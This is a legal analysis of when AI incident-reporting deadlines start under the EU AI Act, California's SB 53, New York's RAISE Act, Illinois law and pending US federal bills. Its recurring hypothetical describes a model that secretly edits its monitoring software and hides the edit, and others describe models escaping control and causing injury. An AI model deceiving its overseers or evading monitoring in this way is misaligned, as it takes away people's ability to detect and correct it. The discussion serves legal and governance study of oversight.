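Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information about them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 33 of the GDPR uses the same phrase, but Article 55 sets no deadline in hours or days and doesn't mention awareness. A provider could argue that the time before it knew of an incident doesn't count as undue delay, and the AI Office could reply that taking months to notice the incident was itself undue delay.

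The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines, from two to fifteen days depending on the harm. Under Measure 9.3, these run from when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". A developer may therefore know about a disaster for weeks without any deadline running, if it doesn't know that its model was involved.

A model can be involved in an incident without having caused the harm, and the Code also covers incidents in which the signatory only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm. A developer that knows an attacker used its model can't delay its report until it has worked out whether the attack would have succeeded anyway, because the reporting period has already begun.

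As under the GDPR, the first report can be incomplete. According to METR, signatories then submit an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. A developer therefore has little reason to delay its first report until it understands the whole incident.

### How the involvement test postpones the start

Suppose that on March 1 an attacker permanently disables the control systems of a regional water utility. Staff at an AI developer read about it the next day. On March 20, the utility's investigators tell the developer that the attacker used its model to write the malicious code, and they send the account details. The developer matches these to its own records on March 23.

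This kind of harm has the shortest reporting period, two days, which runs from awareness of the model's involvement. The report is therefore due on March 22, or on March 25 if the developer isn't aware until it has checked its records. If the period ran from awareness of the incident, the report would be due on March 4.

The Code's trigger doesn't settle which of the two March dates is right. Under the EDPB's test of reasonable certainty, the reporting period would probably start on March 22 if the investigators' evidence was good, or slightly later, after a short check, if it was thin. The AI Office doesn't have to adopt a test from data protection law, but it has good reason to. The EU's Court of Justice would interpret both laws, and the Irish regulator's argument about keeping a reporting duty effective applies to both.

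It is harder to say what the developer should have done between March 2 and March 20, when it might have found the attacker's account by searching its records. The GDPR's duty to act on an initial alert would count against a company that didn't look. But a controller investigates a suspected breach of data in its own care. An AI developer can't search its records after every cyberattack or suspicious death in the news, most of which have nothing to do with its model. A duty to check would need a trigger that points to the model, such as a police inquiry, a user's complaint or a news report that names it.

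The Code requires signatories to tell deployers and users about their reporting channels, which makes such signals easier to send. This helps when somebody downstream knows which model was involved and wants to report the incident. An attacker won't report it, and neither will the family of a person who died after long conversations with a chatbot, unless they find the conversations.

A developer's own choices also affect when it can connect its model to an incident. If it deletes conversations after a few days, it may have none left to match when investigators contact it, which can postpone the deadline. A short retention period isn't evidence of bad faith, since there can be good reasons for it, including user privacy. If people run a downloaded copy of the model on their own computers, the developer may have no records at all.

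The involvement test makes almost no difference when the incident happens inside the company. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer knows its model is involved as soon as it knows of the theft. The deadline is easiest to postpone for deaths, injuries and damage outside the company.

Some test like this is necessary, because a developer can't usefully report an event it has no reason to connect with its model. The Code could have used a weaker condition, such as reason to suspect that the model was involved. Under that condition, the developer in the example might have had a deadline in early March if the news reports had mentioned its model.

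### Article 73: a causal link with an outer limit

Article 73 of the AI Act covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The 2026 omnibus on AI postponed the main requirements for these systems. A provider must report a serious incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

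A provider must report within 15 days even if it is still investigating, and it can't wait that long if it finds a probable link sooner. If it doesn't have all the facts by the deadline, it may file an incomplete report and complete it later.

Suppose the emergency software wrongly ranks a patient as non-urgent on March 1, and the patient suffers serious harm. The hospital tells the provider on March 9. If the provider finds a probable fault on March 12, it must report at once. If it is still looking for the fault, it must report by March 24 anyway.

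Article 73 refers to the awareness of the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer", meaning the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital. The deployer's awareness probably matters only when the deployer itself has to report. Deployers must immediately inform the provider of a serious incident, and the reporting duty applies to them if they can't reach the provider. The hospital may have known since March 2, so the limit would be March 17 if its knowledge did count against the provider. The Irish regulator's reasoning about processors doesn't easily extend to the hospital, which is the provider's customer and doesn't work on its behalf.

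A court that wants to keep the 15-day outer limit effective should also accept that a provider can be aware of a serious incident before it knows that its system led to the harm. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm such as death or serious injury, so a provider could argue that it wasn't aware of a *serious incident* until it knew of that link. But the provider must already report immediately once it establishes a causal link. If awareness also required the link, the 15 days would start only when a report was already due, and the limit would have no effect.

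The European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 takes a broad view of indirect causation, including cases in which a person acts on the system's output, such as a doctor who chooses the wrong treatment because of a mistaken analysis of a medical image. A provider therefore can't delay its report by arguing that the doctor made the final decision. It still needs to learn that the doctor used its system, but this is usually easier than with a general-purpose model, because a high-risk system has a defined use and its provider often knows which organisations have bought it.

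## Discovery: California's 15 days

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". The law's 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers also starts when the developer "discovers" the danger. European regulators have explained awareness in guidelines and decisions, but California's discovery trigger is newer and has no comparable guidelines or decisions.

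The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines twelve terms, but not "discover". It refers to a developer discovering an incident, discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk, and discovering "information about" an incident it has already reported, in which case it may amend the report. The 15 days run from discovering the incident itself, so the start depends on how much a developer has to know about an incident to have discovered it.

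### Learning the facts or recognising the category

On what can be called the facts reading, the 15 days start when the developer learns what happened:

1. The statute defines critical safety incidents as events, such as a loss of control that injures someone.
2. Whether an event fits the definition depends on what happened, not on whether anyone at the company has noticed that it fits.
3. People can discover a thing without knowing what it is.
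4. A developer therefore discovers a critical safety incident when it learns the facts that make the event one.

On the classification reading, they start when the developer learns that the event meets the legal definition:

1. The statute counts from discovering "the critical safety incident", not from discovering an event or a set of facts.
2. A critical safety incident is a legal category with several conditions.
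3. People who don't know that a thing belongs to a category haven't discovered a thing of that category.
4. A developer therefore discovers a critical safety incident only when it concludes that the event qualifies.

The disagreement is about the third premise, and ordinary English supports both versions of that premise. People credit Columbus with discovering America although he thought he had reached Asia. Galileo saw Neptune and recorded it as a star, but people don't generally credit him with discovering the planet.

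The rest of the reporting section fits the facts reading better. The drafters wrote "discovers that" in the 24-hour rule, where they wanted the developer to have reached a conclusion about the incident, but not in the 15-day rule. They also allowed amended reports, so they expected some developers to file before knowing everything. And if a developer had already classified the event when the 15 days began, it's hard to see why it would need two more weeks to write what the statute calls a "short and plain statement".

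The report must also explain why the incident qualifies, which a developer can't do until it has classified the event. This supports the classification reading only weakly, because the developer can do this work during the 15 days.

According to the Legislature's findings, reporting is meant to keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A deadline that starts only after an internal review, however long that takes, serves this purpose badly. The Irish regulator made a similar argument against Twitter.

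### The deception case

When somebody has been hurt, the two readings often give nearly the same date. A developer that knows it lost control of its model, and that this caused an injury, has little left to decide about whether the event is reportable. The dates can be further apart for deception, because the conduct must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In the example of the model that hid its edit to the monitoring software, suppose an engineer traces the edit to the model on June 1, and colleagues rule out a bug and a forgotten test by June 4. Safety staff and lawyers then debate the risk until June 29, when they conclude that the event qualifies. On the facts reading, the report is due by June 19, or by June 16 if the engineer's finding alone counts as discovery. On the classification reading, it is due by July 14.

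The gap between the two readings is wider if the group gets the answer wrong. Suppose it concludes on June 29 that the increase in risk wasn't material, and the Attorney General later persuades a court that it was. On the facts reading, the developer missed its deadline in June. On the classification reading, it never discovered a critical safety incident, so it never had a deadline. Under this reading, an honest mistake would excuse the developer, and a self-serving one might too. The developer could also avoid the deadline by not deciding, because SB 53 doesn't set a time limit for reaching a conclusion.

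The facts reading is also hard to apply here, because the risk is partly a question of fact. The team may need two weeks of tests to find out whether the model hides its edits regularly or did so once, which bears directly on how dangerous it is. A developer could accept the facts reading and still argue that it didn't have all the relevant facts until mid-June.

One reply is that the statute's test is the manner of the deception, which the engineer saw in the logs on June 1. This is persuasive if the model took elaborate steps to hide what it did, but weaker for a single ambiguous edit, which may not demonstrate much until people know what else the model can do. The facts reading therefore limits the delay to the time a developer needs to learn what happened and how dangerous it was, which can still be weeks.

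### Earlier versions of the law

The deception category once had no risk test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on July 16, describes a version that covered any deceptive technique a model used to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The two readings would have differed little under that text, because the developer would not have had to assess risk. By early September the bill included the risk test, and the trigger was still "discovering".

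The July version also covered any theft of model weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. By September, according to the committee's later analysis, legislators had limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, one of several changes meant to address opposition to the bill. The change also postponed the deadline. Suppose a developer notices a theft on March 1, the thieves use the model to injure someone on April 20, and the developer learns of the injury and its cause on May 5. Under the July text, the report would have been due by March 16. Under the enacted law, the deadline is May 20 at the earliest, on either reading.

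The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), an earlier AI safety bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, used a different trigger. It would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, counted from when they learned of it or learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. An incident had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". That is hard to judge, but the deadline could start before the developer had finished judging it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 kept a risk test, at least for deception, but not the reasonable-belief wording.

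A developer's lawyer would argue that the Legislature knew how to start the period at a reasonable belief and chose not to. This is probably the best argument for a late start, but it doesn't fully support the classification reading. Leaving out "reasonable belief" suggests that a developer must actually know the facts, even if a reasonable person would have inferred them, but it doesn't suggest that the developer must also know how the law classifies them.

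It's also doubtful that anyone chose the word "discovering" for its meaning. SB 53 was a new and much narrower bill that followed the recommendations of an expert working group. In the parts of his veto message that the committee quotes, Newsom objects to which models SB 1047 covered, not to its reporting trigger. In July, the committee contrasted SB 53's 15 days with the 72 hours "of becoming aware" in New York's bill, but didn't discuss whether awareness and discovery meant the same thing.

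### Discovery in the data-breach statute

California also uses the word "discovery" in its data-breach law. On October 3, 2025, four days after approving SB 53, Newsom signed SB 446, as Orrick's *California strengthens its data breach notification requirements* (2025) reports. The old law required companies to notify affected residents "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay". Senator Melissa Hurtado, the bill's sponsor, called the lack of a firm deadline a "critical loophole", according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

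Companies now have 30 calendar days from "discovery or notification of the data breach" to give notice, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. The statute doesn't define discovery either, but it lets a company delay notice as necessary "to determine the scope of the breach" and restore its systems. This provision makes sense only if a company can discover a breach before it knows the scope. If "discovery" has the same meaning in SB 53, a developer can discover an incident before it has worked out how serious it is.

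A developer could answer that SB 53 contains no such allowance, so "discovering" itself must leave time for the investigation. It could also point out that the data-breach law expressly covers data that a company reasonably believes an intruder has acquired, while SB 53 has no equivalent phrase. But the Legislature may have left out the allowance because it thought that 15 days and the right to amend a report were enough. On balance, the data-breach law modestly supports the facts reading.

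### When suspicion is enough

California courts have argued about discovery for much longer in cases about the time limits for filing a lawsuit. Under the discovery rule, the time limit doesn't start until the plaintiff discovers, or has reason to discover, the grounds for the claim. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 455. Statute of Limitations* (2025), a model jury instruction, collects the leading cases. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that "it is the discovery of facts, not their legal significance, that starts the statute".

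In *Norgart v. Upjohn* (1999), the same court explained that plaintiffs discover a claim once they at least suspect that someone has done something wrong to them, in the everyday sense of "wrong". They don't need proof or a legal theory, because they can look for the facts before the time to sue runs out. Under *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), they must then investigate reasonably, and courts treat them as knowing what a reasonable investigation would have revealed.

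The case closest to a developer's position is *Gutierrez v. Mofid* (1985), decided by the Supreme Court of California. Lina Gutierrez alleged that she had agreed only to an exploratory operation to remove a tumour or her appendix. She woke to find that the surgeons had performed a hysterectomy, and she believed almost at once that they had done something wrong. In April 1979 a malpractice lawyer told her there was "no provable malpractice". She found another firm and sued in November 1980. The court held that her one-year limit for suing had begun by April 1979 at the latest, and that the lawyer's mistaken advice didn't postpone it.

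By the same reasoning, a developer that knows what its model did can't postpone discovery by getting a legal opinion that the event falls outside the statute. *Norgart*'s everyday sense of "wrong" also suggests a workable test for deception. A developer would discover the incident when it first suspected, in ordinary terms, that its model had deceived it in a way that made a disaster more likely. In the example, the date of discovery would probably be June 1 or June 4.

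The analogy is imperfect because the statute in *Gutierrez* expressly covers what a patient "should have discovered", and SB 53 doesn't. Time limits on lawsuits also exist to protect defendants from old claims, and the court in *Gutierrez* thought it fairer for the plaintiff to bear the consequences of bad advice than for an uninvolved defendant to do so. In incident reporting, the public is the uninvolved party, so that fairness argument carries over reasonably well.

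The low standard of suspicion is less suited to a reporting deadline. Gutierrez had a year to investigate after her suspicions arose, while a developer would have 15 days. A court could reasonably hold that discovery concerns facts and still require more than a suspicion of them.

### Cal OES and companies' own definitions

Cal OES could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its own interpretation. Its web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, refers readers to the text of the bill but doesn't explain when a developer has discovered an incident. *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, lists how to triage incident information as one of the choices California makes at the start of implementation.

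The statute gives Cal OES one indirect way to change the trigger. The reporting section, on Counsel Stack, lets the agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal standard instead of California's. If the federal deadline ran from a reasonable belief, the developer would have to use that trigger, and missing the deadline would violate SB 53.

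Without official guidance, companies have to decide for themselves what "discover" means. In January 2026, Corey Gray and Rachel Noveroske of the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner advised general counsel to define undefined terms that trigger reporting deadlines, giving "discover" as their example. This is sensible, because a company that settles the question in advance won't be arguing about it during an incident, when it has an interest in the answer. But a company could define discovery as late as the day its review committee reaches a conclusion. A court wouldn't have to accept this definition, although the company could cite it as evidence of good faith.

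A company's definition of discovery would carry more weight if it were public. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and comply with a safety framework, which includes how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A developer whose framework defined discovery as learning the facts would have to follow that definition, but SB 53 doesn't require the framework to define discovery. The July version of the bill would have required more detail about incident response, including whom the developer would notify and when.

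### The 24-hour rule

The 24-hour rule applies once a developer has discovered both a critical safety incident and that the incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the risk, which may be days after it discovers the incident.

Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that it has lost control of a model, injuring a factory worker. On March 9 its analysts find that the model can also operate machinery at another site, where people are working. The developer has until March 10 to tell the police or another suitable authority, and its report to Cal OES is still due by March 16. The statute does not restart the 15 days when the developer alerts law enforcement. The committee's September analysis could suggest a new period ending around March 25, because it describes developers as still having 15 days after that alert.

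The classification reading is more persuasive here. To discover *that* an incident poses an imminent risk, a developer arguably has to recognise the danger, and the statute doesn't define "imminent" or set a deadline for assessing it. If the facts available on March 1 already pointed to the other site, a regulator could argue that the 24 hours began then. The developer would answer that nobody had yet recognised the danger. Not assessing imminence may delay the developer's call to the police, but it doesn't delay the report to Cal OES.

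The committee added the rule in July after comparing SB 53's 15 days with New York's 72 hours and asking whether the Attorney General, who was then to receive the reports, could respond quickly enough to an imminent threat. Its example was a developer detecting that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. It isn't clear that the enacted rule covers this, because the danger has to come from a critical safety incident, and every kind except deception requires harm that has already happened. An unreleased weapon may not have harmed anyone. If a model escapes its developer's control and is about to cut the power to a hospital, neither deadline starts until it does harm, unless it has also deceived its developer in the way the statute describes.

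## Reasonable belief: New York, Illinois and the federal bills

New York, Illinois and the sponsors of a federal bill all use the wording from SB 1047 that California left out of SB 53. Under each text, a developer has 72 hours to report after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. New York's law has a second trigger, a determination, and it is unclear how the two relate.

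### What the developer knows and what it concludes

The test is objective and depends on what a reasonable person would believe given the facts the developer has. The 72 hours can start even if an engineer reads the altered logs and dismisses them as a bug, as long as a reasonable person with the same logs would have believed that the model tampered with them. An engineer's hunch is not enough without facts that would support a reasonable belief.

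The law attributes only the inference to the developer, not the evidence, so an alert that nobody opens still can't support a belief.

It's less clear how strong the facts have to be. On a strict view, they are sufficient once it would be reasonable to believe an incident has occurred, even if doubt would also be reasonable. On a lenient view, they are sufficient only once doubt would be unreasonable. The wording favours the strict view, because a belief can be reasonable without being the only reasonable one, as when two doctors reasonably disagree about the same scan.

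This matters most for deception, where competent teams may disagree about the risk. On the strict view, a serious disagreement would usually be enough to start the 72 hours. A court might hesitate to penalise a company for siding with those who doubted the risk. But in New York a premature report does a developer fairly little harm. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) allows developers to amend reports and exempts all reports from the state's public records law.

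### The federal cyber incident law

Congress used a similar phrase in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. A covered organisation must report a serious cyber incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours after it "reasonably believes" that the incident has occurred, according to the statute's text on GovInfo. The statute doesn't define the phrase, as the National Law Review pointed out.

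Read literally, CIRCIA's trigger is weaker than New York's because the organisation must actually believe that the incident occurred, and that belief must be reasonable. If a company refuses to believe evidence of an incident in its own logs, its 72 hours might never start. New York avoids this problem because its trigger doesn't require anyone to hold the belief.

CISA's proposed rule, published in April 2024, deals with part of the problem by limiting the time for preliminary analysis. According to the agency's commentary, quoted in Mayer Brown (2024), a company should do this analysis as soon as reasonably practicable after becoming aware of an incident, and in most cases it should take "hours, not days". CISA expects subject matter experts, not executives, to do it.

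Suppose an alert arrives at 9:00 on a Monday and specialists need five hours to confirm an intrusion. The report is due at 14:00 on Thursday, 72 hours after they confirm it. A company that left the decision to its executive committee the following week would be ignoring the guidance, although it might still argue that it had not formed a reasonable belief until the committee met.

Hours are probably also enough for a developer to establish that its model hid an edit from it, but not to run two weeks of tests on whether the model does so regularly. A developer could therefore accept CISA's approach for establishing what happened and reject it for assessing risk. Neither New York nor Illinois has published anything comparable, and New York's statute does not specify how quickly a developer must do the preliminary work.

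CISA's commentary isn't final either. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule, which went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, so more than four years after Congress chose the phrase, there are no enforcement decisions on it like the ones on Twitter and Booking.com.

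### How New York's wording changed

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it, or after learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one had occurred, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The reasonable-belief trigger could only bring the deadline forward, because a developer that has learned of an incident already has the facts for a reasonable belief.

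According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. In her memorandum on the bill, she referred to a determination, a trigger the June version didn't have.

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the amendments on January 8, 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces "learning of" an incident with "a determination" and keeps the reasonable-belief phrase. The final law has the same sentence, which requires a developer to report "within seventy-two hours from a determination" that an incident has occurred "or within seventy-two hours of" learning the facts that support a reasonable belief that one has.

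The amendments also changed what the developer has to believe. Under the June bill, unauthorised access to a model's weights could be reportable if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The final law uses California's definition, which requires a death or an injury. If a developer notices a theft of weights on March 1, the thieves injure someone on April 20, and the developer learns of the injury on May 5, the final law requires a report by May 8. The June bill would probably have required one by March 4. The nine-week difference comes entirely from the definition, because in either case the developer reasonably believes on March 1 that the theft occurred.

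### Does the earlier date govern?

The final sentence doesn't specify which date starts the deadline when the two differ. In the example of the model that hid its edit to the monitoring software, engineers rule out innocent explanations by June 4, and safety staff and lawyers formally conclude on June 29 that the event qualifies. Assuming the facts known by June 4 are enough for a reasonable belief, the report is due on June 7 if the earlier date governs and on July 2 if the developer may use either date.

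July 2 is 13 days after California's deadline, if the 15 days there run from learning the facts. New York would get its report later than California, even though its reporting period is one-fifth as long.

A developer has a decent argument that it may choose which deadline to meet. Someone who must act within one period or within another ordinarily complies by meeting either. The sentence repeats "within seventy-two hours", so it appears to set two deadlines rather than one deadline with two possible starts. Section 1428 of the same act requires large developers to renew their disclosure statements every two years, when ownership of the model changes or when the information materially changes, "whichever occurs earlier". The drafters could have used the same phrase in the reporting section to make the earlier date govern, but they did not.

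The developer could add that the governor negotiated to replace "learning of" with "a determination." If the earlier date always governs, that change made almost no difference, because a company seldom reaches a formal conclusion before it has facts to support one.

The argument for the earlier date is that letting the developer choose between the dates would leave the reasonable-belief phrase with little effect. A developer that let June 7 pass could meet on June 29, formally determine that an incident had occurred, and report on time on July 2. The phrase would bind only a developer that never made a determination. If the governor and the legislature had wanted the deadline to run only from a determination, they could have deleted the older phrase. They kept it, presumably to limit the new one.

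The legislature's findings support the same conclusion. The legislature found timely reporting "essential" to keep public authorities promptly informed of risks, and a deadline that a company can restart by holding a meeting doesn't serve that purpose. The SEC's rule also counts from a determination, but it forbids unreasonable delay in reaching one, and New York's law has no such safeguard.

"Or" also commonly joins two events that each create a duty on their own. If a landlord must inspect a boiler within a week of a complaint or within a week of a failed test, a failed test a month after a complaint doesn't cancel the deadline set by the complaint.

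Lawyers on both sides would invoke the principle that every phrase in a statute should have some effect, but it doesn't clearly favour either of them. If the earlier date governs, the determination phrase adds little. It would still give the state a documented date, since a company that had formally concluded there was an incident couldn't argue that its facts were insufficient. The phrase might also cover determinations by others. The second phrase refers to "the frontier developer" learning facts, but the first doesn't specify who must make the determination, so a finding by federal investigators could arguably start the 72 hours. That is probably a drafting accident, and a court would be reluctant to hold a developer to a finding it hadn't heard about.

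On balance, the earlier date is the better interpretation, mainly because the alternative would let a developer that missed the earlier deadline still count as on time. But the absence of the words "whichever occurs earlier" weakens this interpretation, and a court deciding whether to impose a penalty might give the developer the benefit of the doubt.

### What a determination is

The dispute matters less if an engineer's confirmation counts as a determination. The RAISE Act doesn't define the word, but the Department of Financial Services, which houses the new AI office, already uses it in its cybersecurity rule. That rule requires financial firms to report an incident as promptly as possible and no later than 72 hours "after determining" that it has occurred.

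Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide for insurance agencies, takes a relaxed view of what counts as a determination. It could occur when an agency's technology staff confirm that somebody hacked its systems, or when a supplier reports a breach, and no committee is necessary. If the AI office reads the RAISE Act the same way, the determination in the example could fall on June 4, and both phrases would give a deadline of June 7.

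The comparison works well for a theft or a loss of control, which technical staff can confirm. It is harder to apply to deception, because technical staff cannot confirm a "materially increased catastrophic risk" from a log. A developer could also point out that the cybersecurity rule requires reports "as promptly as possible", while the RAISE Act omits those words.

The office could resolve most of these questions. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has opened registration for large developers, who must register by January 1, 2027. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17.

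DIGIT has apparently not issued any rule or guidance on when the 72 hours begin, though § 1429 authorises it to adopt rules implementing the act. One sentence confirming that the earlier date governs would remove most of the ambiguity that "or" creates, and it would be much easier to write now than after a developer has relied on the other interpretation.

### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 has no determination phrase, so the developer in the example must report by June 7 and cannot argue for a second date. A developer covered by both states' laws would therefore gain little from the choice of dates in New York, since its Illinois report would be good evidence that it already had a reasonable belief.

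The single trigger still leaves room to argue about how strong the facts must be, and for deception that argument could last for weeks. But a developer in Illinois would have to defend its delay by discussing the evidence rather than pointing to the date of a meeting.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, has the same trigger as Illinois. Section 4(h)(1) would give a frontier developer 72 hours to report after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred with one of its models. The report would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

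The subsection is headed "Discovery of a critical safety incident", so its drafters apparently considered a reasonable belief a kind of discovery. This is slightly relevant to interpreting California's law, but a heading in an unenacted federal bill is weak evidence of what California's legislators meant.

The bill's definition of an incident would make more practical difference than its trigger. Its list of incidents resembles the one in the state laws, but a theft of weights or a loss of control would count even if it hurt nobody. The developer would need to believe fewer things, so its belief would become reasonable sooner. In the example of the theft noticed on March 1, the report would be due on March 4, as under New York's June 2025 bill. Deception would still have to meet a risk test, so most of the uncertainty about when the 72 hours start would remain in those cases.

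The start date would also affect the size of the penalty, because each day of a continuing violation would count separately, at up to $1 million a day. The bill would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this clause as aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act and capabilities

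The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a June 2026 bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, is also pending. It would require a developer to report to the Secretary of Commerce within 7 days after the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. The Secretary could shorten this period and would decide which developers and models the act covers.

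As in CIRCIA, the developer itself must hold the belief. Two items on the bill's list give the developer more discretion. An attempted theft of weights is reportable only if the developer "reasonably assesses" that the thief had a credible prospect of getting them, so a developer that hasn't made an assessment could argue that it has nothing to report yet. Evidence that a model can automate AI research is reportable only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

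For deception, however, the bill is stricter than any of the state laws. It covers behaviour indicating that a model is attempting to deceive its operators or evade human oversight, even if the behaviour does not increase catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations is narrow. In the monitoring example, the engineer's finding on June 1 would probably be enough for reasonable belief, so the report would be due on June 8. If the belief became reasonable only after colleagues had ruled out a bug, the report would be due on June 11. If a developer under New York's law could wait for its committee, the bill's 7-day period would require a report weeks before New York's 72-hour period did.

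The list also includes capabilities, such as the ability to help people build biological weapons or to attack critical infrastructure at a dangerous scale. A capability develops during training rather than occurring as an event, and the developer learns of it from tests, often gradually. Yet the 7 days run from a belief that the activity "has occurred".

Suppose an automated test on June 1 indicates that a new model can break into simulated industrial control systems. Outside specialists reproduce the result on June 10. On June 24 an internal panel concludes that the ability could pose a serious risk to public safety. The report could be due on June 8, June 17 or July 1, depending on which event made the belief reasonable.

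June 10 seems the most natural choice, since a single automated result may be an error and the panel's conclusion adds no new facts about the model. But if the developer's previous model could already do this and the new one is stronger, the developer might have a reasonable belief before running any test, and the deadline could begin as soon as the new model exists.

A reasonable-belief trigger is probably still the best option for capabilities. An occurrence trigger would have no clear event to date the deadline from, and a determination trigger would let the panel choose the start date. The reasonable-belief trigger would work better if the Secretary's guidelines named particular test results that are enough to establish reasonable belief. The bill requires guidelines within 180 days of enactment and directs the Secretary to avoid unnecessary ambiguity, so the guidelines could do this.

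The federal government has also given developers a less formal instruction. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that in October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told AI developers to disclose any incident with their models immediately. "Immediately" doesn't specify when the reporting period begins. It could mean immediately after the event, after an engineer notices it, or after the company is satisfied that it was an incident. The task force put an official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents, and that process will need to specify which of these applies.

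### Is reasonable belief earlier than reasonable certainty?

In ordinary usage, a reasonable belief should arise before the "reasonable degree of certainty" in the GDPR guidelines, because people reasonably believe many things they aren't certain of.

None of these laws sets a probability, but rough numbers can illustrate the difference between reasonable belief and reasonable certainty. In this example, investigators are looking into an injury at a factory where a model controlled some of the machinery. On Monday they think there is a 30% chance that the model escaped its developer's control and caused the injury. Logs that arrive on Wednesday raise their estimate to 65%. The following Tuesday, after ruling out a mistake by the machine's operator, they raise it to 95%. If a reasonable belief needs somewhat more than an even chance, the report is due on Saturday. If reasonable certainty needs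 90%, it is due six days later, on Friday.

The awareness and reasonable-belief tests give the same date when the evidence arrives all at once. In the Booking.com case, a regulator applying a reasonable-belief test would very likely have chosen the date of the second hotel email, as the Dutch authority did. The authority reasoned that the company should have been aware from what the emails contained, which is close to an objective test of the facts the company had.

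For some AI incidents, the reporting period could start later in New York and Illinois than under the GDPR. A controller assesses the risk to people after the GDPR's 72 hours have begun, but for deception, the state periods start only once the developer reasonably believes that catastrophic risk has increased. A test modelled on the GDPR would start the period on June 4, when the engineers are sure that the model hid its edit, and give the developer until June 7 to assess the risk. In New York and Illinois, a developer that honestly needs until June 18 to collect evidence about the risk may not have to report until June 21.

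The state laws require less confidence than the GDPR to start the deadline, but about more things. Legislators could keep the lower standard and simplify the question by starting the deadline when a developer reasonably believes that its model deceived it, and letting the developer assess the risk before the report is due.

### Proving when a belief became reasonable

A state that accuses a developer of reporting late would have to establish which facts the developer had on a particular date, and then persuade a court that those facts were enough for a reasonable belief. The first part is ordinary investigation. System logs would show when the engineer opened the altered file, tickets and chat messages would show whom the engineer told, and test results are usually dated.

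The second part depends on judgement. The state doesn't have to prove that anybody at the company believed the incident had happened, but evidence that someone did would help. If the developer cut off the model's access to its monitoring software on June 5, or hired outside lawyers to advise on reporting duties, a court could infer that people there took the facts seriously. Sensible precautions could therefore count against a developer, which is slightly unfortunate. A court could reduce this problem by accepting that people often take precautions against things they only suspect.

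Hindsight has the opposite effect, because once everyone knows the model was deceiving its developer, the shortened logs look like obvious evidence of it. At the time, they were one alert among several hundred. A fair test would consider what the engineer's other alerts looked like and how often similar ones had turned out to be bugs.

A developer can protect itself by recording, at each stage, what it knew and why that wasn't enough to start the deadline. New York, unlike the GDPR, doesn't require companies to document their incidents. Its five-year retention rule covers the unredacted versions of documents that developers publish, not the logs and messages that would show how an incident was discovered. Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce subpoena records and testimony, and would require every report to include the date or approximate period of discovery.

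New York does have another source of evidence, as does California. Both states require large developers to send the agency that receives incident reports a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer in the monitoring example uses the model internally, so its safety team's work on the risk in June would belong in the next summary. If that summary described a June 10 assessment that found a serious increase in risk, the developer would struggle to argue that it lacked the facts for a reasonable belief until the end of the month.

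## Determination: the SEC's four business days

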